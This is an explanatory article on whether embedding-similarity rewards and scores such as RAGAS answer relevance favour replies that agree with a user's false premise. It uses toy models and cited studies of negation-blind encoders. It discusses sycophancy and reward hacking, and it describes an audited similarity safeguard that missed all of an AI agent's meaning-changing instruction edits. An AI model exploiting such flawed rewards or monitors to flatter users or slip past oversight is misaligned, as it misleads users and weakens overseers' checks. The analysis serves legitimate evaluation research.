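# Do embedding-similarity rewards and judges favour agreement with the prompt?

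## Similarity scores, and what it would mean for them to favour agreement

Language models produce far more text than people can grade, so developers leave most of the grading to computers. One common family of automatic scores measures how close a response is in meaning to another text, such as the user's question or a reference answer. Many developers use these similarity scores only to evaluate finished systems. Others use them as training rewards, so that training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score.

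When a user states something false, a good reply contradicts the user, usually with facts that the user did not mention. That reply may be less similar to the user's text than one that agrees with the mistake. Whether a similarity score rewards the model for agreeing depends on which text the score compares the response with, and on how much the score changes when a response disagrees instead of agreeing.

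### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder assigns to a text, so that related texts get similar lists. The encoder is a neural network, often a small one, and its lists have the same length whether the text is a word or a paragraph. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a system that learns to write posts from the success of earlier posts, using an encoder that produces 384 numbers for each text.

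Much of current practice goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, an earlier language network, compared two sentences by processing them together. This was accurate but so slow that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych retrained BERT to encode each sentence separately, averaging its output vectors into one embedding, which cut the search to about five seconds. They trained it on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and tested it against ratings, from 0 to 5, of how related two sentences are. The use of these ratings matters here because two sentences can be closely related even when one denies the other.

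The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every entry in one vector leaves the cosine unchanged because it depends only on direction. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

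*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) points out that many encoders rate even random sentences as very similar. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

### Policies, rewards and selection

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt *x* and the action is the whole response *y*, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(*y* | *x*) over responses. In each round of training, the model generates responses, a scoring function gives each one a numerical rating called a reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this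 loop in detail. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

One popular version of the loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage that depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

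$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{D}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of response *i*, r̄ is the group's average reward and *D* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Rewards of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 give advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Four rewards spaced ten times as far apart would give the same advantages. This is one reason a small bias in a score can matter a good deal in training.

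Best-of-N sampling uses a score without any training. The model writes N responses, the scoring function rates each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score.

### Three kinds of score

**Similarity to the prompt.** The simplest such score is cos(*f*(*y*), *f*(*x*)), where *f* is the encoder. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has a less direct version called answer relevance. *REANIMATOR* (2025) describes how a language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it might be an answer to. The encoder embeds those questions and the user's, and the score is the average cosine between the user's question and the generated ones. An off-topic answer scores low because it yields questions unlike the user's, but a wrong answer on the right topic does not necessarily score low. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep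 Learning* (2023), a survey, lists as one of the score's drawbacks that it "does not test correctness".

Some scores measure **similarity to a reference answer**, a response *y*\* that the developer takes as correct or ideal. The score is cos(*f*(*y*), *f*(*y*\*)). *From Documents to Dialogue* (2025) uses it for evaluation, with annotated answers as the references. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it as the main training reward for teaching a model a language with little available text. The reward is 0 when the cosine *s* is at or below a threshold τ and (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is higher, so it ranges from 0 to 1. With τ at 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5.

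The reference doesn't have to be written by a person. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a stronger "parent" model answers each prompt, and a weaker "child" model gets a higher reward the closer its answer is to the parent's. *RLNVR* applies the idea more loosely. It compares a new post with every past post, multiplies each similarity by how well that past post did, and uses the largest product as the reward.

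**Learned preference.** A reward model gives a prompt and a response a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*), after training on pairs of responses in which raters preferred one to the other. The standard formula ties the scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so equal scores mean even odds and a large difference means near certainty. In the usual design, as Lambert explains, a language model reads the prompt and response together, and a final layer turns its internal vector for the last token into one number. That vector is something like an embedding, but no step measures its distance from a second text. The raters' choices determine which directions in it raise the score.

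To get a preference from an LLM judge, the developer gives an existing language model a question, two answers and instructions for choosing between them, instead of training a scoring layer. One widely used set of instructions, which Lambert reproduces, lists accuracy as one of six qualities to consider. Developers can use judges in training as well as evaluation. For example, the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes a term that is 1 if a judge rates the response better than a reference model's response and 0 otherwise.

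The three kinds of score differ in their inputs, and this matters more here than the details of any encoder. Similarity to the prompt uses the user's claim but nothing that could show whether it is true. Similarity to a reference uses the truth, provided the reference is right, but never the user's claim. A reward model or judge uses the claim, and how well its score reflects the truth depends on the knowledge and priorities of the raters or the judging model.

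### Repeating, endorsing and being right

Suppose a user writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" This is a false-premise prompt, which states or implies a false belief. The table lists four replies a model might produce and the number of words in each that also appear in the user's message.

| Reply | Text | Words also in the prompt | Endorses the claim | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
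| Restatement | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 6 of 6 | Yes | No |
| Agreement with detail | "Yes, that's right. It is the country's largest city, famous for its harbour and opera house." | 3 of 16 | Yes | No |
| Bare denial | "The capital of Australia is not Sydney." | 6 of 7 | No | Yes |
| Correction | "No, it is Canberra, chosen because neither Sydney nor Melbourne would accept the other as capital." | 5 of 16 | No | Yes |

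The last three columns describe different properties, which discussions of sycophancy often conflate. The bare denial repeats nearly every word the user wrote but rejects the user's belief. The agreement with detail hardly repeats anything and names neither Sydney nor Australia, yet it fully endorses the claim, and everything it adds about the city is true. A reply can also restate the claim without endorsing it, as in "You are asking whether Sydney is the capital of Australia."

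In the table, the responses that endorse the user's claim are exactly the wrong ones, but only because the claim is false. If the user had written "Canberra" instead of "Sydney", "Yes, that's right" would have both agreed with the user and been correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines agreement as the degree to which a response endorses the stance in the prompt, whether or not that stance is true, and counts it as sycophancy only when the stance is false.

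They also exclude ignorance. A model that answers "Sydney" to the neutral question "What is the capital of Australia?" has a gap in its knowledge, so the same answer to a leading question is little evidence of deference. Sycophancy in the strict sense is agreement with a false belief *because* the user expressed it, so a test for it has to compare the model's answers to leading and neutral versions of the question.

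### The agreement gap

For a score *s* and a false-premise prompt *x*, the agreement gap is the mean score of agreeing replies minus the mean score of correcting replies:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \text{mean}_{\text{agreeing } y}\; s(x,y) \;-\; \text{mean}_{\text{correcting } y}\; s(x,y)$$

A positive gap means that the score is higher, on average, for replies that go along with the mistake than for replies that correct it. The gap compares replies to the same prompt, so it can be used even though a cosine of 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself. Shapira and colleagues use nearly the same quantity for learned rewards and call it the mean reward gap. They average over the replies that the model would write before any reward training, so common replies count for more than rare ones. They also sort replies only into endorsing and not endorsing, which would count the bare denial as a correction. Here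 a correction must both reject the false claim and supply the right information, so the gap excludes the bare denial.

One crude similarity score is the share of a reply's words that also occur in the prompt. The bare denial scores 6/7. Replacing its "not" with "still" gives "The capital of Australia is still Sydney", which says the opposite and also scores 6/7. Such a score is blind to stance, meaning that it gives agreement and disagreement the same number when the replies are otherwise equal.

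A score that is blind to stance can still have a nonzero agreement gap. On the four replies in the table, the restatement scores 1.00, the agreement with detail 0.19 and the correction 0.31, and the gap is 0.28 in favour of agreement. Without the restatement, the gap is −0.125, in favour of the correction. Both gaps come entirely from how many of the user's words these replies happen to reuse. If agreeing replies tend to reuse more of them than corrections do, a score that is blind to stance will still favour agreement in practice.

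A score favours agreement in the stricter sense, rather than merely being blind to stance, if a reply scores higher for endorsing the user's claim even when wording, length and detail are the same. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly separate rewards that give different behaviours the same score from rewards that favour some surface feature. They place sycophancy among the surface features. Training on a score that favours agreement pushes the model towards agreement directly. A blind score doesn't push towards either stance as such, so the model follows whatever else the score rewards.

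The two faults require different evidence. Showing blindness requires pairs of replies that differ in stance and as little else as possible, which negation tests supply. The change in stance must then affect the score much less than a harmless rewording does. One well-chosen pair can reveal the problem, but measuring how widespread it is requires many pairs.

Such pairs cannot show what a score rewards in practice, because models seldom choose between "is Sydney" and "is not Sydney". Measuring that requires the agreement gap over many false-premise prompts, using replies like those the policy actually writes. A positive average gap could still come from either stance or wording. Matching the replies for length and overlap helps. A sharper check is to keep the replies fixed and change the user's belief, so that the correction above, without its opening "No", answers a user who said Sydney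 in one case and a user who said Canberra in the other. If its score relative to a reply naming Sydney rises when the user believes in Canberra, the score depends on what the user said. A score based on a fixed reference answer cannot change in this way, because its formula doesn't include the user's message. Any preference for the user's view would have to come from the reference itself.

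## What cosine similarity registers: topic more than stance

The encoder determines whether a cosine score can separate a reply that endorses a claim from one that denies it. Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts that should end up close together in the embedding space, and what counts as close depends on the pairs they choose.

### How contrastive training places texts

Most current encoders learn by contrastive training. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or two sentences that paraphrase each other. At each step the encoder embeds a batch of these pairs. For any text *a* in the batch, its partner *p* is the positive example and the other texts, *n*, usually serve as negatives. The optimizer then adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce a loss such as

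$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(a,p)/t}}{e^{\cos(a,p)/t} + \sum_{n} e^{\cos(a,n)/t}}$$

where *t* is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. The loss is close to zero when the partner's cosine is well above all the others. Reducing it pulls *a* and *p* together and pushes *a* away from the negatives.

In one example, *a* is "What is the capital of Australia?", *p* is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the other two texts in the batch are a bread recipe and a football report. If *p* has a cosine of 0.8 with *a*, the other two have 0.2 each and *t* is 0.1, the loss is about 0.005, which leaves almost nothing to learn. The loss would be the same even if "Sydney is the capital of Australia" had a cosine of 0.79 with the question, because that sentence isn't in the batch. Adding it as a negative raises the loss to about 0.65, and training starts to separate the two answers.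 Random batches rarely contain a wrong answer this similar to the right one, so an encoder can reach a low loss on topic and vocabulary alone.

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) concludes that texts with the same vocabulary, topic and sentence frame end up close together in embedding space whether or not they are true. For example, Marín predicts that the step from a question about Australia's capital to "Sydney" is statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra". This is a working hypothesis that nobody has proved for contrastively trained encoders in general. An encoder trained on many hard negatives (close but incorrect matches) could well be an exception.

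The human ratings that developers use to test encoders also tend to reflect topic more than stance. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 0 means two sentences are about different topics, and 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, which fits a sentence and its denial.

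### Tests with reversed sentences

An early warning that cosine similarity registers topic more than stance came from biomedicine. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2021; first published in a journal in 2019) trained encoders on 1.7 million research articles and compared their cosine similarities with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs. The best single encoder, a version of Paragraph Vector, had a correlation of 0.819 with the experts' ratings.

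The team then made a small contradiction set from the same material. In 13 pairs one sentence negated the other, and in 7 an antonym reversed the meaning. They compared these with 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar. Paragraph Vector gave the highly similar pairs an average cosine of 0.65, the negated pairs 0.93 and the antonym pairs 0.97. All six encoders tested scored both kinds of contradiction above the highly similar pairs. The team ran no significance test because the sets were so small. Developers have also largely replaced this generation of encoders, which included sent2vec and fastText.

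Cao ran a much larger test on eight general-purpose encoders from widely used families such as BGE, E5 and GTE. The test used the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human ratings. A rule-based tool negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao then checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner in the benchmark.

When people had rated the partner between 0 and 0.2, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases. That is reasonable, since "The horse is white" has more in common with "The horse is not white" than with a sentence about something else. For partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. The group rated above 0.8 is the most informative, because the partner there is close to a true paraphrase. The paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of these cases, but in nearly a quarter the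 encoder ranked the negation above it.

One of the examples uses the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to a paraphrase about a polar bear study at 0.96. With eight of the nine encoders Cao tried, the negated headline had a higher cosine with the original than the paraphrase did, and with the ninth, both had a cosine of 0.95.

Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the encoder has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Two older encoders did no better than guessing, which would succeed a third of the time, while the eight general-purpose ones averaged 58.64%. Among three encoders built on large language models, one with 7 billion parameters reached 81.78%, but the other two stayed below 60%. Encoders have improved at this task, though size alone doesn't guarantee a good score.

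A single "not" has little effect on the embedding of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using SONAR, a multilingual encoder, and a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding for Fulbright scholars may be available. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be" gave 0.98, so the negated sentence was closer to the original than the mildly emphasised one. This is only one example, and adding two words may move an embedding further than adding one. Still, many replies to users are at least this long, and often only a word or two at the start shows whether the reply agrees.

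Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) give the clearest test of whether cosine similarity follows wording or opinion in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They study online deliberation, where participants write opinions on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. They had GPT-4o rewrite real opinions in two ways. One version kept most of the wording but took the opposite side, and the other kept the opinion but changed the wording. An encoder gets an item right if the original has a higher cosine similarity with the reworded opinion than with the opposing one.

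In one item, the original statement was that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The flipped version, that it should be illegal because religion does have a place in politics, had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, higher than the 0.82 for the reworded version, which supported secular legislation. The table shows results on 875 such items and on ordinary statements, where the encoder had to rank a statement the participant liked above one they liked less. Guessing would score 50% in every column. The last column shows results for a fix described below.

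| Encoder | Ordinary statements | Flipped against reworded | Flipped against reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The ordinary statements show why the weakness is easy to miss. People who share an opinion often share vocabulary too, so cosine similarity can match opinions somewhat better than chance through wording alone. When the statement with the more similar wording expresses the opposite opinion, three of the four encoders still score it as more similar most of the time.

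### How much of this is wording

Apart from the SONAR example, these tests compare a reversal that keeps most of the original words with a paraphrase that changes many of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that this makes encoders look worse than they are. A writer can usually reverse a sentence by inserting or swapping a word or two, but restating it afresh means replacing nearly every word. Frias measures overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. If embeddings reflect wording at all, this difference gives the reversal a large advantage unrelated to stance.

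To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, Frias used a language model to generate four kinds of variant for each original sentence, with the same or opposite meaning and in close or distant wording. Nine encoder configurations scored the variants on two tasks. The measure was the probability that a text with the same meaning gets a higher cosine similarity than one with the opposite meaning, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is wrong every time.

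Earlier tests had in effect compared close reversals with distant rewrites. On that comparison, 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task scored exactly 0. With overlap held equal, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.815. The best two encoders scored 0.79 to 0.90 when a complete reversal was compared directly with a paraphrase, both with about 0.72 overlap. In 29 of 36 matched comparisons, a reversal moved the embedding further than a restatement did.

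This is the best evidence against the common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation. It also changes how to read the 6.3% score on the opinion benchmark. Blair and colleagues deliberately set wording against stance, so the score shows that wording outweighs stance in that encoder, but not how much stance would count if the wording were equal. Frias's own test is small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, labels from one annotator, and short instructions from software and medicine. Even so, the contrast with wording is large, since all nine configurations separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, at 0.975 or better.

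In practice, the texts being compared are not matched for wording. Frias audited a working safeguard meant to raise an alarm when an AI agent's rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", but the two instructions had a cosine of 0.9608, and the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60. The cosine was an even poorer guide to edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. Replacing the safeguard's encoder with the one that did best in the matched test left its performance at chance.

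A good encoder registers which side a model's reply takes, but the side often affects the similarity score less than ordinary differences in wording do.

### Stance in the vector, and its weight in the cosine

An embedding can encode stance clearly even if reversing the stance barely changes its cosine similarity to the original. Suppose stance accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, and reversing it changes nothing else. The stance part of the cosine then goes from +0.01 to −0.01, so the cosine with the original falls from 1 to 0.98. Anyone who knew which direction encoded stance could read it without error, but the cosine adds that direction's contribution to all the others.

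*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative from its embedding. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, trained to predict one property. Across eleven encoders, including recent ones such as Qwen3-Embedding, the probes were up to 91.3% accurate. Yet sentence pairs with the same sentiment had an average cosine similarity only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than pairs with opposite sentiment. Sentiment differs from stance towards a claim, but *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar result for negation.

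*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* compares BERT's embeddings of sentences with and without a negation and finds 13 individual dimensions that strongly track the difference.

Blair and colleagues give the idea a formula. They split each embedding into a part that carries stance on the topic, with subscript *S*, and a remainder that carries wording, style and everything else, with subscript *T*. For an original opinion, the cosine of the reworded version minus the cosine of the flipped version is then

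$$\cos(\text{original}, \text{reworded}) - \cos(\text{original}, \text{flipped}) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

where Δ_S is the difference due to stance and Δ_T the difference due to the remainder. Cosine gives the two terms equal weight, whatever their size. In the flipped items Δ_S is positive and Δ_T is negative, and the encoder gets the item wrong whenever Δ_T is larger in magnitude.

They tested this account by leaving sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learning a projection for each topic that reduces every embedding to 20 numbers. They trained the projections on participants' votes on ordinary statements, with no flipped examples. Distances between the projected embeddings ranked the reworded opinion ahead in 81.1% of the flipped items, compared with 48.3% for plain cosine similarity. So the original embeddings already contained much of the information that separates the two sides. The drawback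 is that each topic needs its own votes.

Work on encoders that handle images or sound as well as text suggests the same explanation. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which embeds pictures and captions in one space so that users can search for pictures with words. They ranked pictures by similarity to a caption naming an object, and again by similarity to the same caption with "no" in front. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.94. Pictures without the object should score higher for the "no" caption, but did so in only about 12% of comparisons.

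The team then split the caption's embedding into the part that the object's name alone would produce and a remainder. Ranking pictures by the remainder alone put those without the object ahead in 68% of comparisons. The embedding therefore encoded negation in roughly the right direction, but too weakly to change the ranking by the full embedding. For captions of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, with a success rate of 17%, so giving it more weight could not help.

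*The Sound of Absence* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in encoders for text and audio. In one of its two models, switching a caption between affirming and denying a sound changed the embedding 0.12 times as much as naming a different sound. These encoders are used for a different task from those that score replies, so the numbers don't apply to both, but the text-only probes show an imbalance in the same direction.

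### Repairs trained on negated sentences

If the usual training data contain too few close rivals, an obvious fix is to add more. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) built a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations or similar contradictions and half paraphrases. They used it, together with human-rated translations, to retrain two models. NegMPNet is based on the encoder all-mpnet-base, and its embeddings are still compared by cosine similarity. NegBLEURT is based on BLEURT, a learned metric that predicts a quality score from a reference text and a candidate text.

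The table shows how much each score falls when a translation contains a particular error, relative to the score of the correct translation. NegBLEURT started from a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, so those two columns compare different models. The MPNet columns show the same model before and after retraining.

| Error | all-mpnet-base | NegMPNet | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
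| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong name | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gains on negation are large and extend to antonyms, but NegMPNet became less sensitive to wrong names. This matters for corrections because replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" changes a name and may involve no negation. Neither model is very sensitive to wrong numbers.

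Retraining also made NegMPNet worse at finding documents, lowering its average score over 20 retrieval tests from 43.1 to 36.1. One of the steepest falls, from 46.5 to 19.5, was on ArguAna, where the task is to find a good counterargument to a given argument. A search engine needs opposing texts on the same topic to have similar embeddings, so some of what looks like a defect in a reward is useful in retrieval.

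Cao's repair avoids this cost by leaving the encoder as it is and changing the comparison only for tasks that need negation. It starts from triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation. For each entry *k* of the embedding, Cao calculates how much that entry adds to the paraphrase's cosine and subtracts what it adds to the negation's. The average of this difference over all the triplets, rescaled so that the largest is 1, is *v*ₖ. The entry's weight is

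$$w_k = \frac{e^{\alpha v_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha v_j}}$$

where α controls how sharply the weights favour entries that respond to negation. Multiplying each embedding by these weights before taking the cosine raised the average success rate at telling paraphrases from negations from 77.25% to 81.93%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

Weights learned from simple negations added only 2.4 points on SemAntoNeg, which mixes negations and antonyms. Weights learned from 200 examples from the test itself raised the average from 59.2% to 73.7%, and using 1,000 examples added little more. The method can therefore make similarity scores more sensitive to negation with few examples, but it works much better when those examples contain the kind of negation being tested.

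Blair and colleagues retrained whole encoders on synthetic opinions, each with a flipped and a reworded version. Two encoders rose to about 80% (last column of their results above). The other two improved by around 20 points or more but still did worse than guessing. Retraining achieved even less in CLIP. Alshehri and colleagues tested five variants that other teams had trained to handle negation or caption structure, and pictures without the object scored higher in only 9.3% to 19.0% of comparisons. When they instead used the original encoder to score the object's presence and reversed that score outside the encoder, they succeeded in 88.7%.

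These repairs all move agreement and denial further apart, but none makes the score depend on whether a claim is true. The added separation helps when the comparison text is right, but it penalises corrections when that text is a user's mistake.

### A model with three coordinates

A toy embedding of three numbers, for topic, stance and new content, illustrates the balance between topic and stance. The table applies it to the prompt from the user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital and to the four replies from the previous section.

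| Text | Topic | Stance | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 3 | *s* | 0 |
| Restatement | 3 | *s* | 0 |
| Agreement with detail | 3 | *s* | 2 |
| Bare denial | 3 | −*s* | 0 |
| Correction | 3 | −*s* | 2 |

These values are illustrative, not measured. Every text has the same topic, and a positive stance means the text supports the claim about Sydney. The number *s* sets how strongly the encoder registers stance. When *s* is 0, the bare denial and the restatement have the same embedding.

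For a claim and its plain denial, the model gives

$$\cos = \frac{9 - s^2}{9 + s^2}$$

When *s* is 0.3, the cosine is 0.98, the value that Kersting and colleagues found for their negated sentence. When *s* is about 0.42, it is 0.96, as for the two instructions about the study drug. The cosine falls to 0.80 when *s* is 1 and reaches 0 only when *s* is 3, where stance counts as much as topic. These examples illustrate the scale of *s* but don't estimate it for any encoder, because the model has no coordinate for wording. The model gives a close copy and a free paraphrase the same embedding, although Frias found that real encoders separate them almost perfectly.

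The model also gives the agreement with detail and the correction the same new content, although the agreement actually describes a harbour and an opera house while the correction names Canberra. This deliberate simplification leaves stance as the only difference between the two replies, so any difference between their scores in the model comes from *s*.

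## Scores that compare the response with the prompt

The most direct score of this kind is the cosine between the embeddings of the reply and the user's message. In the three-coordinate model, the message claiming that Sydney is the capital has the embedding (3, *s*, 0). The table gives each reply's cosine with this message for an encoder that registers stance fairly strongly (*s* = 1) and one that barely registers it (*s* = 0.3).

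| Reply | Embedding | Cosine when *s* = 1 | Cosine when *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | (3, *s*, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with detail | (3, *s*, 2) | 0.845 | 0.833 |
| Bare denial | (3, −*s*, 0) | 0.80 | 0.980 |
| Correction | (3, −*s*, 2) | 0.676 | 0.817 |

For the correction at *s* = 1, the products of matching entries add up to 9 − 1 + 0 = 8, and the two lengths are √10 and √14, so the cosine is 8/√140, or 0.676.

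The restatement scores highest in both columns and the correction lowest. Best-of-N sampling with this score on these four replies would therefore always select the one that repeats the user's mistake. The order of the other two depends on the encoder. The detailed agreement scores higher than the bare denial with strong stance, but much lower with weak stance.

### The cost of disagreeing and the cost of adding information

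The correction's cosine is the product of two simpler ones:

$$\cos(\text{message}, \text{correction}) = \frac{9 - s^2}{9 + s^2} \times \sqrt{\frac{9 + s^2}{13 + s^2}}$$

The fraction on the left is the cosine of the bare denial, which disagrees but adds no information. The square root is the cosine of the detailed agreement, which adds information but doesn't disagree. When *s* is 0.3, disagreeing lowers the score by about 2% and adding information lowers it by about 17%. When *s* is 1, disagreeing lowers it by 20% and adding information by about 15%. The two reductions are equal when *s* is about 0.88.

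The negated sentences in the previous section had cosines of 0.96 to 0.98 with their originals, which correspond to values of *s* between 0.3 and 0.42. In that range, a correction scores lower than agreement mainly because it has to add new words. To correct a user who is wrong about Australia's capital, a reply has to include "Canberra", which isn't in the user's message, but it can agree without adding anything.

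Extra content lowers the score of agreeing replies too, so the agreement gap depends on how much those replies elaborate. Averaging the restatement with the detailed agreement gives a gap of 0.25 when *s* is 1 and 0.10 when *s* is 0.3. Leaving out the restatement reduces these gaps to 0.17 and less than 0.02. For an encoder that represents stance weakly, most of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference for replies that add nothing.

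Shortening the correction raises its score. "No, it's Canberra" might have a new-content value of 1 instead of 2. With *s* at 0.3 it scores 0.930, well above the detailed agreement, but with *s* at 1 it scores 0.763, which is still below it. Training a policy on this score strongly favours short replies that stay close to the user's words, whichever side they take. Older metrics for dialogue systems similarly rewarded copying.

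The model doesn't account for wording, which could change the order of replies whose scores are close. In the running example, the correction reuses more of the user's words than the detailed agreement does, and that could easily outweigh a difference of less than 0.02. Corrections often state the false belief to reject it, while an agreement such as "Yes, that's right" can leave it unmentioned. The model's prediction that restatements score highest is therefore much more likely to hold than its prediction that agreement scores higher than correction when both add the same amount of detail.

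### Working back from the answer to the question

RAGAS answer relevance takes a less direct route. The paper that introduced it, *Ragas* (2023), counts an answer as relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately, and deliberately leaves factual accuracy out of the definition. The score is the average cosine between the user's question *q* and the *n* questions, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, that a language model writes from the answer:

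$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(f(q_i), f(q)\big)$$

The toolkit's documentation page, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, gives 3 as the default for *n* and explains that someone who sees only a proper answer should be able to work out what the question was. In its example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. The reply "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, so it scores lower than a reply that also names Paris. Padding also lowers the score, because some of the generated questions will be about the padding.

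Recovering the question from an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a set of notes from a genetics data project, lists three questions generated from the sentence "Air pollution is the most cited environmental factor for the onset of asthma." One is "What is the most cited environmental factor for the onset of asthma?", and the other two are close variants. None mentions air pollution, because a question normally leaves out the thing it asks for. If the sentence had named moonlight instead, the same three questions would have fitted and the score would have been the same. A better encoder couldn't fix this, because the encoder never receives the false answer.

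The running example shows what happens to the user's false premise. The questions in the table are illustrations, and a real model might well write different ones.

| Reply | A question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Restatement | "What is the capital of Australia?" |
| Agreement with detail | "Is it the country's largest city?" |
| Bare denial | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" |
| Correction | "Why did Australia choose Canberra as its capital?" |

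For the prompt "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?", the bare denial probably scores highest, because the question generated from it is almost the same as the user's. A yes-or-no question can be answered either way, so the generated question doesn't show whether the response agreed. The detailed agreement probably scores lowest, because the model that writes the questions sees only the response, which never mentions a capital. The correction loses some similarity because its generated question lacks the false premise, and some more because it explains *why* Canberra is the capital. If it were shortened to "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it would lead to the same question as the restatement and get the same score.

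Answer relevance, then, does not systematically favour agreement on yes-or-no questions, but it does when the question contains a false premise. Suppose the user asks, "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" If the reply agrees, saying "Australia chose Sydney as its capital because of its harbour", the question generated from it will be close to the user's own, with a cosine near 1. A good reply, "Australia chose Canberra as its capital as a compromise", leads to the question "Why did Australia choose Canberra as its capital?", which matches the user's less closely.

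The two replies have nearly the same form and length, and the correction scores lower because the question reconstructed from it lacks the user's premise. If the user had asked about Canberra instead, the order would reverse. So on this question, answer relevance fails the sharper check described earlier, in which the replies stay fixed and only the user's belief changes. The difference in score may be small, since many encoders produce similar embeddings when only a name changes. But it always favours agreement, because no correction can score higher than an exact reconstruction of the user's question.

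### The zero for evasive answers

Answer relevance also has a rule for answers that avoid the question. Under the instructions that GeneNetwork reproduces, the language model must mark an answer as noncommittal if it is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". The Ragas documentation page gives the formula but doesn't mention this step. According to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, the manual for a reimplementation that copies the RAGAS instructions, the model makes this judgement each time it writes a question. If it marks the answer as noncommittal every time, the score becomes 0 whatever the cosines are.

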